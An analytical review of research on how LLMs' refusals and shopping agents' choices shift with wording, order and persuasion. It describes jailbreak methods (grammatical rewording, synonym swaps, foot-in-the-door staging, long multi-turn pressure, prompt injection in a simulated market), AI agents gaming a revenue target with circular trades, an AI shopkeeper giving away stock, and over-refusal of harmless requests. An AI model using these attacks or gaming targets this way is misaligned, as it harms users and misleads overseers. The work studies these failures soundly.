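Some of the variation in refusals comes from features of a request that have little to do with harm. In *Mood Matters* (2026), Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, changing the mood, tense or voice while trying to keep the meaning. They tested 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted a request as successful if the model gave harmful help at least once in ten tries. The same form was the most effective on every model, raising the success rate by between 15 and 71 percentage points over the plain command. Larger models were not reliably more resistant,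 and in three of the eight model families the larger model had the bigger increase.

Rewording and repetition reinforced each other. In Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model that Klerings and colleagues studied more closely, the worst form added 24 points when the model always produced the most likely continuation, and 60 points when the attacker got ten tries with sampled responses.

The models' internal activity still seemed to reflect whether a request was harmful. A simple classifier using that activity could tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones about 70 per cent of the time, including in the grammatical forms where refusals failed, though that is only moderately better than guessing. Klerings and colleagues then strengthened a feature inside Gemma 2 2B that normally responds to commands. The model now refused every harmful request it had previously answered, while strengthening randomly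 chosen features had this effect only 18 per cent of the time. Weakening the feature made the model comply with only 8 per cent of the harmful commands. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both the harm and the grammar. A likely cause is that the examples used in later training are mostly commands. More varied examples cut the highest attack success rate from 85 to 8 per cent.

Changing a single word can also affect whether a model refuses. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that eight models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that their method had marked as unimportant changed refusals by at most 2 points. Adding an irrelevant word, such as the name of a weapon, to requests that the models had answered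 raised refusals by 10 to 49 points. One model refused even though, in a separate conversation, it could usually pick out the irrelevant word.

This is a larger-scale version of the mistake about how to "kill" a computer process. The model has the facts and would apparently treat the word as irrelevant if asked, but the word still changes its choice. Removing this dependence on framing would make models more helpful to honest users. It would also make them harder to misuse, since well-chosen synonyms got more harmful requests answered.

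Wording is far from the whole explanation. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a borderline request. The researchers rewrote each request to stay on the same topic without asking for anything a person could use. In 263 cases, the model then answered every time. A model that reacted only to alarming topics would have kept refusing some of the rewritten requests.

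### When a new description changes the request

It is often unclear whether two requests are equivalent. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) gives a harmless example. When researchers asked for a list of local doctors or nursing homes, the model never refused. When they asked for advice or about whom to trust, it refused between 64 and 84 per cent of the time. This suggests framing dependence, because a person who needs a doctor wants a name in either case. But telling someone whom to trust means vouching for that provider, and a careful adviser might give out a list but decline to vouch for anyone on it.

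A system may have good reason to change its choice when a request is reworded. The new wording may call for a different answer, as a story about a burglary differs from a plan for one, or it may give the system a reason to change its mind about who is asking or what they will do. If it does neither, a system that changes its choice is framing dependent.

A stated purpose can be real evidence, depending on who tends to state it. Suppose that helping an attacker does 19 times as much harm as helping an honest user does good, so that the system should help only if it is more than 95 per cent sure that the user is honest. Of the people who make a certain request, 90 per cent are honest, which is odds of 9 to 1. If honest people mention a professional purpose three times as often as attackers do, the odds for someone who mentions it are

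9 × 3 = 27 to 1

or about 96 per cent, and the system should help. Once attackers learn to mention the purpose just as often, it no longer distinguishes anyone. The odds go back to 9 to 1 and the system should refuse. A coherent system can thus accept a sentence as evidence one month and disregard it the next, without any change in its preferences. An unverified claim loses its value because it works, whereas a credential that is hard to forge keeps it.

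Researchers can reword a claim to test whether a model responds to its meaning or its wording. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports such a test on small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. The models refused more often when told that a request came from a lawyer or a supreme court, and the effect remained when the claim was paraphrased. For Llama, the two versions of the lawyer's claim led to 11 and 12 refusals in 200 requests, and the two versions of the court's claim to 15 and 16. The models were evidently responding to what the claim meant, so this is a poor example of framing dependence. The extra refusals hardly show good judgment, though, because lawyers and courts have ordinary reasons to ask about crimes.

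### Setting one norm against another

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière suggests why such appeals can work. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms sometimes conflict, for example when an accurate answer is dangerous or a safe one leaves a student without help. An attacker describes a situation in which refusing seems to violate one norm, usually helpfulness, so that this norm becomes more prominent than the one against harm. On Millière's account, the model then follows whichever trained disposition the wording activates most strongly.

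People face the same conflicts, but can often settle them by reasoning. Millière uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a duty that carries some weight and what one ought to do all things considered. Someone who comes across a serious accident on the way to meet a friend has a reason to keep the promise to meet and a stronger reason to help, and can work out which should give way by thinking about both. Fraudsters succeed against people too, particularly when the victim is hurried, tired or upset. Millière takes this as support for the account, because people deliberate badly in those conditions. However, the comparison is based on research into moral judgment and fraud, not on trials that put the same requests to people and models.

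A model would be incoherent if it gave norms different weights when the facts were the same and only the emphasis had changed. Trading one norm off against another is not incoherent by itself, and the equation for when to help a supposed security tester includes such a trade-off.

Millière argues that a model that falls for an implausible story is not simply ignorant, because models can usually identify the same story as implausible when asked directly. This is the test for telling incoherence from ignorance, because it shows that the model has the relevant knowledge but that whether it uses that knowledge depends on the question. Ignorance also doesn't explain why some plausible appeals succeed, since the conflict would remain even if every word were true.

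Reasoning models pose a more serious challenge because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and so appear to do the deliberating that Millière finds missing. Millière tested one of them, DeepSeek's R1, with several appeals of this kind. R1 sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer anyway. In another trial, it refused in its final answer but had already written the dangerous information in its visible reasoning. These trials show that reasoning does not guarantee a consistent choice, but they don't measure how often such failures occur.

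OpenAI's o1 is a better test, because OpenAI trained it to reason about written safety policies. It blocked more harmful requests and wrongly refused fewer legitimate ones, as one would expect if deliberation helps to settle conflicts between norms. In one benchmark, 28 per cent of attacks using the most effective jailbreak techniques still succeeded. In a public contest, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o, which does not reason first. Millière considers the method promising but insufficient. Since o1 and R1 are about two years old, their failures are weak evidence that models cannot learn to resolve such conflicts. Even a model that learned to resolve them would still be vulnerable to attackers who lie to it.

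Experiments on appeals within a single message give mixed support. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Xie and colleagues in which persuasion made models more likely to comply, but when they added single words that hinted at authorisation, education, a profession or a defensive purpose, none of these groups of words lowered refusals in the model they tested. A single word is a much weaker appeal than a story, so this result does not refute Millière, but it suggests that merely alluding to a good cause is not enough to reduce refusals.

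The explanation also fits appeals better than it fits paraphrases. Changing a verb's mood or swapping in a synonym gives the model no new reason to help and creates no conflict that deliberation could settle. But in both paraphrases and Millière's cases, training tied the refusal to features of its examples that an attacker can change without changing the harm.

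## Requests made in stages

An attacker can also keep a request the same and change what comes before it, which may change the answer if the system is order dependent. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) observes that this effect is well known in survey research, where people's answers can change a great deal with the order of the questions. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that models complied much less often with a multi-turn jailbreak when the researchers shuffled the earlier turns and kept the final request. The content was the same, so the order must have mattered, although a shuffled conversation is also harder to follow.

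The order of requests helps an attacker most when each request asks for slightly more than the last. This is the form of misuse closest to a money pump, because the system accepts each request given the one before, but would have refused the whole if asked for it all at once.

### A rule that moves

Suppose a publisher's assistant answers booksellers' questions about a forthcoming detective novel. It should reveal no more than 10 per cent of the plot, but it grants any request that goes at most 5 percentage points beyond what it has already revealed. The assistant refuses a bookseller who starts by asking for the whole plot. Another bookseller, who already has the permitted 10 per cent, asks for 5 percentage points more each time and has the whole plot after 18 requests.

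The assistant's choices form a cycle. It prefers revealing 15 per cent to stopping at 10, 20 to stopping at 15, and so on up to 100, but it also prefers 10 to 100, since it refuses to reveal everything at once. No stable set of values fits these choices. Let *V*(*x*) be the value it places on having revealed *x* per cent. Then

*V*(100) − *V*(10) = [*V*(15) − *V*(10)] + [*V*(20) − *V*(15)] + … + [*V*(100) − *V*(95)]

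If every step is an improvement, every bracket is positive. The left side is then positive too, so the assistant should have revealed the whole plot when first asked. An assistant with stable values would stop at the first step that made things worse, even if it considered only the next request.

The bookseller can stop at 100 per cent because the assistant cannot take back what it has revealed, whereas the dean had to lead the candidate back to the first of the three contracts. But the assistant has the whole conversation in its context, unlike a model that receives the parts of a task in separate sessions, so it can use the standard ways of avoiding money pumps. Thornley's rule would stop the assistant at 15 per cent, because the assistant ranks revealing 20 per cent as worse than revealing 10 per cent, the option it gave up in the first step.

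A single mistake can lead even a coherent assistant to disclose more. Once it has revealed the murderer's name, keeping the motive secret may protect very little, so it may as well reveal that too. The first disclosure was a loss and the later ones are small gains, which is consistent with a stable *V*. An attacker who gets one such mistake, perhaps by repeating a request until random sampling produces it, can then get the rest.

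### A small request first

People who have granted a small request are more likely to grant a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini under the name "commitment", along with six other principles of persuasion from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. The two test requests, both of which the model should refuse, were to insult the user and to explain how to make a restricted local anaesthetic. For each principle and each request, the study ran 1,000 conversations that used the principle and 1,000 that did not, for a total of 28,000. Across the seven principles, persuasion raised average compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent.

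In the commitment condition, the user first made a milder request of the same kind, which the model granted. The effect was close to total, and it was smaller but still large when the researchers returned to the question with newer models:

| Request | Asked directly | After a milder request |
|---|---|---|
| Insult, GPT-4o mini (2025) | 18.8% | 100% |
| Restricted drug, GPT-4o mini (2025) | 0.7% | 100% |
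| Six regulated substances, three newer models (2026) | 47% | 83% |

The direct rate for the drug is sensitive to wording. In the control messages for the other six principles, Meincke and colleagues surrounded the same request with neutral text, and the model answered between 1.0 and 99.9 per cent of the time, depending on the control. Framing alone could therefore change the model's response rate almost as much as commitment did. Commitment was still the most reliable of the seven principles when they added three more insults and two more drugs.

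*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) describes the later experiment, which covered 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models reasoned before answering. The seven principles together raised compliance from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. The models sometimes remarked in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them, but noticing this did not make them immune. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that it would be surprising if the problem ever disappeared completely.

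These results apply to borderline requests. The researchers chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, so that compliance could rise or fall. If a model already complies 47 per cent of the time, an attacker could simply repeat the request. The 2025 drug result is more worrying because GPT-4o mini almost always refused the direct request, although that model is now old and weak.

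### Consistency as a lever

Cialdini attributes the effect in people to a desire to act consistently with what they have already done. If something similar is true of language models, staged requests are a puzzling case of incoherence, because the attacker relies on a kind of coherence. A model that has granted one request can stay consistent by granting a similar one. But it would have refused the second request in a new conversation, so staying consistent within this one makes it less consistent across conversations.

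Consistency favours the attacker because the attacker chooses which request comes first. If the model had first refused the stronger request, consistency would have been a reason to refuse the milder one too. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Singhania and colleagues in which the success rate of attacks over several turns fell from 54.7 to 6.6 per cent when the model's first response was a refusal. The conversations that began with a refusal may also have involved requests that the model was more likely to refuse anyway.

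The door-in-the-face technique is the reverse of the foot in the door: someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for less. The paper tests it on nine models with requests for a critical opinion about an institution. The models got the same request directly, after a harmless factual question on the same subject, or after refusing a much more extreme version of it. These are the compliance rates for five of them:

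| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the extreme version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Earlier requests affected how all five models responded, but not in the same direction. After refusing an extreme version of a request, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more likely to refuse the next version, while Opus 5 was more than twice as likely to comply, so not all models simply repeat their last decision. The paper suggests that a refusal commits the model only to the reasons it gave. A model that has declined to rank every institution as a matter of objective fact can still give one hedged opinion without contradicting itself, and Opus 5 ended 90 per cent of its refusals of the extreme version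 with an offer to do something else. Asking for the extreme version first did not significantly increase compliance with requests from public safety tests, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code.

Asking a harmless question first lowered compliance in all nine models, so a friendly exchange does not by itself make a model more compliant. The contrast is sharpest for GPT-5 mini, which was tested in both experiments. A harmless question cut its compliance from 46.0 to 11.5 per cent. In the commitment condition, an earlier answer of the same objectionable kind raised the share of requests it did not refuse from 32.7 to 65.8 per cent. The two experiments used different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the earlier answer has to resemble the one the attacker wants.

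*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) isolated the effect of a model's own words on its later answers. Armstrong inserted "yes" or "no" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this changed the model's answer to a different question about the same thing. The experiment covered 3,600 pairs of questions and 22 open models. In all but one model, the inserted word changed the probability of a "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points.

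In the three models trained only to predict text, an earlier "yes" made a later "yes" more likely for 63 to 93 per cent of the pairs. In 15 of the 19 models with further training, it did so for fewer than half. Answering "no" after a "yes" is sometimes consistent, since someone who has called chess mainly a hobby might be expected to deny that it is a sport. But the logic of the questions cannot explain why one model went from 12 to 81 per cent when Armstrong changed only the standing instructions, from answering a survey to being a helpful assistant. An attacker therefore cannot count on one "yes" leading to another, although none of Armstrong's questions was a harmful request and the answers were single words.

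In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) offer a reason why small steps might work better than large ones. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, recorded each model's position on a seven-point scale, and then argued for another position. On average, the models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the distance when that position was one or two points away, but only 7 to 24 per cent when it was four or more points away. If a model covered 15 per cent of a six-point gap and 40 per cent of a two-point gap, one argument for a position six points away would move it 0.9 points, while three successive arguments, each for a position two points beyond its current one, would move it 2.4 points. Wang and Koch did not test such a series, and the pattern mostly disappeared when they used factual questions.

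They also told each model that it had previously given an answer it had not given. GPT-4o adopted the false answer 91 per cent of the time when told it was its own, 44 per cent when it was attributed to the user, and 17 per cent when it was attributed to another AI. Five newer models adopted a false answer presented as their own only 12 to 42 per cent of the time. Developers seem to have made models considerably less susceptible to this tactic, perhaps as a side effect of training them not to agree with whatever users tell them.

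### Long conversations

Two-turn experiments cannot show what happens when someone keeps going. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a second copy of each model play a user who would not give up, and had a separate classifier judge every reply. They tested three open models on one request for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier judged safe, with the medical request first:

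| Model | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% / 100% | 46% / 55% | 28% / 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% / 100% | 43% / 61% | 22% / 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85% / 100% | 38% / 52% | 15% / 36% |

A longer conversation gives the attacker more tries, which can make staging look more effective than it is. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn attack may beat another only because it has a larger search budget. Salmani and Lewis avoid this problem by reporting how safe the replies are at each point in the conversation, rather than whether the attack has succeeded by then. Their figures did not stay level, as they would have if extra tries were the whole explanation.

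Two requests and three fairly small models are a narrow basis for a general claim, and the decline depends on a single classifier's judgments. An older result supports the same claim. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet*, human testers working over several turns succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against defences that had held automated single-message attacks to success rates below 10 per cent. Because the attackers differed as well as the number of turns, the comparison doesn't show how much the turns contributed.

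The values a model states can also drift during a conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its position on 54.7 per cent of the questions and Claude 4 Sonnet on 24.9 per cent. Both models also changed their actions in related tasks in about 40 per cent of cases. When one model tried to persuade the other, stated positions shifted early, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. These figures don't measure how often safety fails, because Geng and colleagues picked risky requests on which the two models disagreed, and a model that was at first willing to help could be persuaded to refuse.

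### Why the answers change

One explanation is that models imitate the text they learn to predict, in most of which a speaker who has answered three questions of a certain kind answers the fourth. Meincke and colleagues favour a version of this, in which models have learned from human writing that people follow through on their commitments. Imitation fits the shuffling experiment, since only a series that rises step by step has an obvious continuation, and it fits Armstrong's text-prediction models, which tended to repeat their answers. It fits the further-trained models less well, and it does not predict that Opus 5 would become more compliant after a refusal, unless the model is imitating a person who makes a concession.

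Another possibility is that the developer's instructions and refusal training have less influence as the conversation fills with other text. If so, a long conversation on any subject should weaken refusals. This cannot explain the commitment effect, which needs only one earlier exchange. *ALTSTEER* (2026) measured an internal signal associated with refusal and found that a harmless exchange on the same topic barely weakened it. The signal was active for 93.0 per cent of harmful requests when they came alone and for 89.5 per cent after the exchange. Because this test used only one exchange, the loss of influence could well still account for some of the slow decline between the sixth and the 51st reply.

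Salmani and Lewis found that the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as increasingly safe while the model's replies continued to get worse. This suggests that the accumulated history matters more than the latest message, which is compatible with both imitation and lost attention. A follow-up can also look harmless while asking for more of what came before. One could separate the two explanations by putting the same harmful request after fifty turns of harmless talk and after fifty turns of partial concessions. Salmani and Lewis did not run this comparison.

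The model may also change its answer because the user has given it good arguments or convincing details, which is reasonable and not incoherent. This may explain some of the drift in the debates. However, GPT-5 changed its position on only 13.5 per cent of political questions after reading long texts about politics, and on 1.7 per cent after doing its own research. The debates used different questions, but if information were the main cause of the drift, reading would probably have had a larger effect.

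Learning from the earlier exchange is a poor explanation of the commitment effect. The model learns only that the user asked for something milder first. Honest users sometimes do this, but an attacker who knows the technique has an extra reason to. If attackers do this more often than honest users, the milder request is evidence that the user is an attacker, and the model should become more cautious. The model learns nothing about the user from its own first answer. A new employee might reasonably treat a predecessor's decision as evidence of what the firm allows, but the model made the earlier decision itself, with the same knowledge of the rules.

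One could check whether the model has really learned from what the user told it by starting a new conversation that includes all of that information, leaves out the model's own earlier answers, and ends with the final request. If the model still helps, the information has convinced it, rightly or wrongly. If it refuses, its earlier answers had led it to help. Isak and Dressman's experiment with divided projects came fairly close to this test. The attack succeeded about 70% as often when the parts arrived all at once as when they were spread across a single conversation.

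## AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate

An AI agent that spends its user's money is in much the same position as the job candidate with the three contracts, because it makes real exchanges with a party that wants the money. But the money belongs to the user, so whether a trade was a loss depends on the user's preferences.

Suppose an agent pays €12 for a lamp it could have bought for €10. It may have chosen inconsistently, picking the more expensive offer only because of the order in which the lamps appeared. Or it may have believed a false claim about the lamp, given in because the seller asked nicely, or bargained badly. Even a perfectly coherent agent could make any of these last three mistakes.

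### Where a product appears on the page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They asked three models to choose one product for a shopper with no stated requirements. For each of eight types of product, they made 500 versions of the page, randomly shuffling the positions, adding labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", and changing the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because these changes were random, differences in quality cannot explain why the agents preferred some positions.

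All three models favoured the top row, although they disagreed about the columns. To compare this effect with the effect of price, one can ask how much more a seller could charge in a better position without losing sales. If *a* is the appeal that the position adds and *b* is the appeal lost when the logarithm of the price rises by one, the price can rise by a factor of

e^(*a*/*b*)

| Model | Price rise offset by moving to the top row | Price rise offset by an "Overall Pick" label |
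|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 113% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 138% |

These figures don't mean that a seller can charge double for the same thing. The same equation predicts that GPT-4.1 would miss a 1 per cent discount on one of eight otherwise identical products about 87 per cent of the time. But when Allouah and colleagues tested the model on products that differed only slightly in price, it missed the cheapest about 9 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, missed a 1 per cent discount more than 63 per cent of the time. Position seems to matter most when the agent has to weigh brands, prices and ratings against one another, and in those cases it is harder to say that the user has lost anything.

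Most of the effect of position remained when the researchers told the agents to ignore position, which suggests that much of it is order dependence rather than a reasonable inference from the fact that many shops list their best products first. The effect also remained when the agents received a plain ranked list instead of a web page. But a seller cannot rely on a particular weakness for long. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

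Sellers can also rewrite their descriptions. Allouah and colleagues gave a model the sales figures for all eight products and asked it to improve one product's description without inventing features. In 6 of 24 combinations of product type and buying model, a single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of sales, by 9 to 24 percentage points. The increase is due to framing dependence if the new text only rearranges the facts, but if the text mentions a real feature that the old one left out, the agent may be right to change its choice.

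### Labels and defaults

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models pairs of real products and added a line of text to one product's page, for example calling it a best seller. Over more than 80,000 trials, they also varied which product the agent saw first. GPT-4.1 Nano was about 90 percentage points more likely to choose the first one, and ratings and prices had little effect on its choice. This is a very clear case of order dependence, though in a small and now old model.

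When the two products had the same price and rating, the added line shifted most models' choices by 10 to 60 points. When products kept their original prices and ratings, the line shifted the choices of thirty people by 9.9 points, compared with 13.4 for GPT-5 and 37.2 for Claude Sonnet 4 on the same pairs.

An agent that follows such a label is not necessarily incoherent. If two products match in price and rating, choosing the one that sells better is a sensible way to break the tie. If the claim is false, the agent's mistake is believing it. Another of the lines offered a second item free, which changes what the buyer gets. When Cherep and colleagues told the agents that the user distrusted expert recommendations, those recommendations lost almost all their effect. The agents had apparently relied on expert recommendations because their instructions didn't cover the user's preference, which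 a user can state in one sentence.

An agent can sometimes benefit from being easily led. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had models play a game in which a player pays to look inside baskets of prizes and then chooses one, and compared the results with those of people in an earlier experiment. In half the games, players could accept a default basket straight away. People earned an average of 161 points without the default and 175 with it. GPT-4o Mini earned 143 without it, less than the 150 it would have got by choosing at random, and 180 with it. Accepting the default was usually a good idea because it was the basket with the most prizes, but a shop might set a very different default to increase its own profit.

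More reasoning helps agents resist some of these influences but not others. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth et al., 2026) describes an experiment that sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery to choose between two products in each of six categories. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without any influence, they would have chosen the target product half the time, because the researchers made each product the target equally often.

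| How the shop favoured the product | Chosen without reasoning | Chosen with extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| It was already selected | 92% | 86% |
| A label said it had the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

When Gemini 3.5 Flash reasoned, the share of agents that kept the preselected product fell from 84 to 48 per cent, about what one would expect by chance. Keeping the default is better evidence of inconsistent choice than following a satisfaction label, because an agent that thinks about the label has a reason to follow it, while a ticked box provides no information about the tomatoes. Even so, an agent that was indifferent between the two kinds of tomato left its user no worse off by keeping the default.

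### The price of an hour

An agent may also have to decide how much money would make up for an inconvenience to its user. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, told six models that a user had arrived for an appointment and could get a partial refund by waiting. They varied the refund and looked for the amount at which the model would accept half the time. They then repeated the experiment in other languages. These are the prices of a 60-minute wait:

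| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | Over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | Over €1,000 | Over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

Cedro and colleagues describe the effect of language as up to two orders of magnitude, though Llama's price in Chinese was more than a thousand times its price in English. Two models can value an hour differently without either being inconsistent, just as two advisers can. Gemini's 20 cents is only a poor guess at what most people would want. Differences between languages are harder to defend. The prices do not follow the cost of living, so a model using the language as a clue to where the user lives would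 not explain them.

A clinic could use Llama's prices to run a money pump. It offers the agent €1, in English, for an hour's delay, and the agent accepts. It then offers, in French, to restore the original time for €5. If the agent now values the hour at €6.14, it pays, and the user ends up with the original appointment and €4 less.

The experiment doesn't show that this would work. It measured how much the models would accept for waiting, but not how much they would pay to avoid it, and people often give very different amounts for the two. The researchers also translated the whole prompt, including the assistant's instructions, which a clinic would not control. They suggest that such shifts could make attacks possible, but they did not try any trades.

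Most of the models also sometimes turned down money offered with no wait, in some cases as much as €1,000. When the researchers asked why, they often got the answer that the offer looked suspicious. Refusing a genuine offer loses money, but caution may be justified in an agent that deals with strangers, because it could protect the user from fraud.

### Taking the first offer

Rival sellers can protect a customer who would otherwise be exploited, as Laibson and Yariv proved, but the customer has to take the better offer. The agents in a simulated market built by Microsoft often did not wait for one. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, had agents look for restaurants and building contractors on behalf of up to 100 customers, while other agents represented up to 300 businesses. They scored each purchase as

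utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. The customers' agents had instructions to find the lowest price that met the requirements.

The agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never accepted the third. Taking the first acceptable offer is a coherent policy if waiting has serious drawbacks, but these agents were supposed to find the lowest price. A business in such a market gains more by answering quickly than by charging less, so competition does little for customers.

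Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat by claiming false awards, inventing reviews, spreading alarm about their rivals, or using prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and mistake it for instructions. Prompt injection often diverted every payment from agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these methods, yet in some conditions it accepted the first proposal every time. It therefore seems that a developer could improve either an agent's resistance to manipulation or the consistency of its choices without improving the other.

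### A shopkeeper that wanted to please

Anthropic tested an agent with real customers in Project Vend, a trial with the safety company Andon Labs. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who tried from the start to make it misbehave.

The agent lost money in several ways, and inconsistency explains few of them. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, which looks like eagerness to please. It also showed poor business sense by ignoring an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

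The discounts come closer to incoherence, because the agent did not keep to a plan it had just endorsed. An employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. But its full history was too long to fit in its context, so it relied on notes, and it may not have had the plan in its context when the next customer asked.

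In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. This suggests that missing information and careless procedure had caused much of the damage, though the newer models may also have contributed to the improvement.

Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to restrain the first. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic suspects that the model's training to be helpful caused many of their mistakes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the trial has since led to shops and cafes run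 by AI.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a more independent check for shopping agents. A second, cheaper model receives only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, and judges whether they justify the purchase. If they do not, the agent has to ask the user before buying. Because the second model never receives the instruction to complete the purchase, that instruction cannot affect its judgment. But a seller who lies in the product information can still deceive both models.

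### Weaker bargainers

An agent can also lose money simply because the other side bargains better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents in the main market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting anyone. In two parallel markets, which did not lead to real exchanges, Anthropic gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

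For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Nothing suggests that Haiku's preferences were less consistent. Haiku either asked for less at the start, as it did in at least one deal that Anthropic describes, or conceded sooner.

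The people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for people with Opus, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. So an operator cannot count on users to report that someone is exploiting their agents.

### Whether anyone has run a full cycle

No published experiment appears to have led a deployed agent through a full cycle of trades that left it with what it had at the start but less money. Chadwick and colleagues tested their money pumps on language models rather than deployed agents. Other work, such as *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), uses someone's past purchases to calculate how much a trader could have extracted, without carrying out the trades. The shopping studies show some of the conditions needed for such a cycle, such as choices that change with position or language,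 but each agent usually buys only once.

One reason may be that a cycle of trades is not worth the effort. It requires selling the agent three contracts in the right order, while a customer can sometimes simply persuade an AI shopkeeper to give away an item, such as a tungsten cube.

Two experiments only superficially resemble money pumps. In *TradeTrap* (2025), tampering with an agent's prompts raised its number of trades from 47 to 391 and reduced its returns. Because the attackers had changed the agent's instructions, the result doesn't show that its own preferences were inconsistent. In another test, false data led the agent to sell its Apple shares, but it kept reasoning as if it still owned them. An agent this confused about its holdings could not use Thornley's rule or walk away after a loss.

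The other experiment, *CoffeeBench* (2026), produced an actual circle of trades. In its simulated economy of coffee businesses, GPT-6 Astra ran two roasters that were judged on revenue. Each sold the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 in revenue and ended up with as much coffee as before, so neither lost anything as measured by revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same target, turned down the same proposal.

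### Harm to other people

The circular trades would have misled anyone who relied on the roasters' accounts, so they could harm investors or lenders even though both agents pursued their targets consistently. The harm here came from a badly chosen target. More coherent preferences would not have prevented it, and might have made the agents pursue the target more reliably.

Manipulating a shopping agent can harm other sellers as well as the user. When a dishonest restaurant in Microsoft's market took a payment, an honest one might have lost a sale. Some of the dishonest descriptions also accused rivals of selling unsafe food. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a larger, hypothetical threat in which an attacker takes over several financial agents and uses them to spread false signals or trigger widespread selling.

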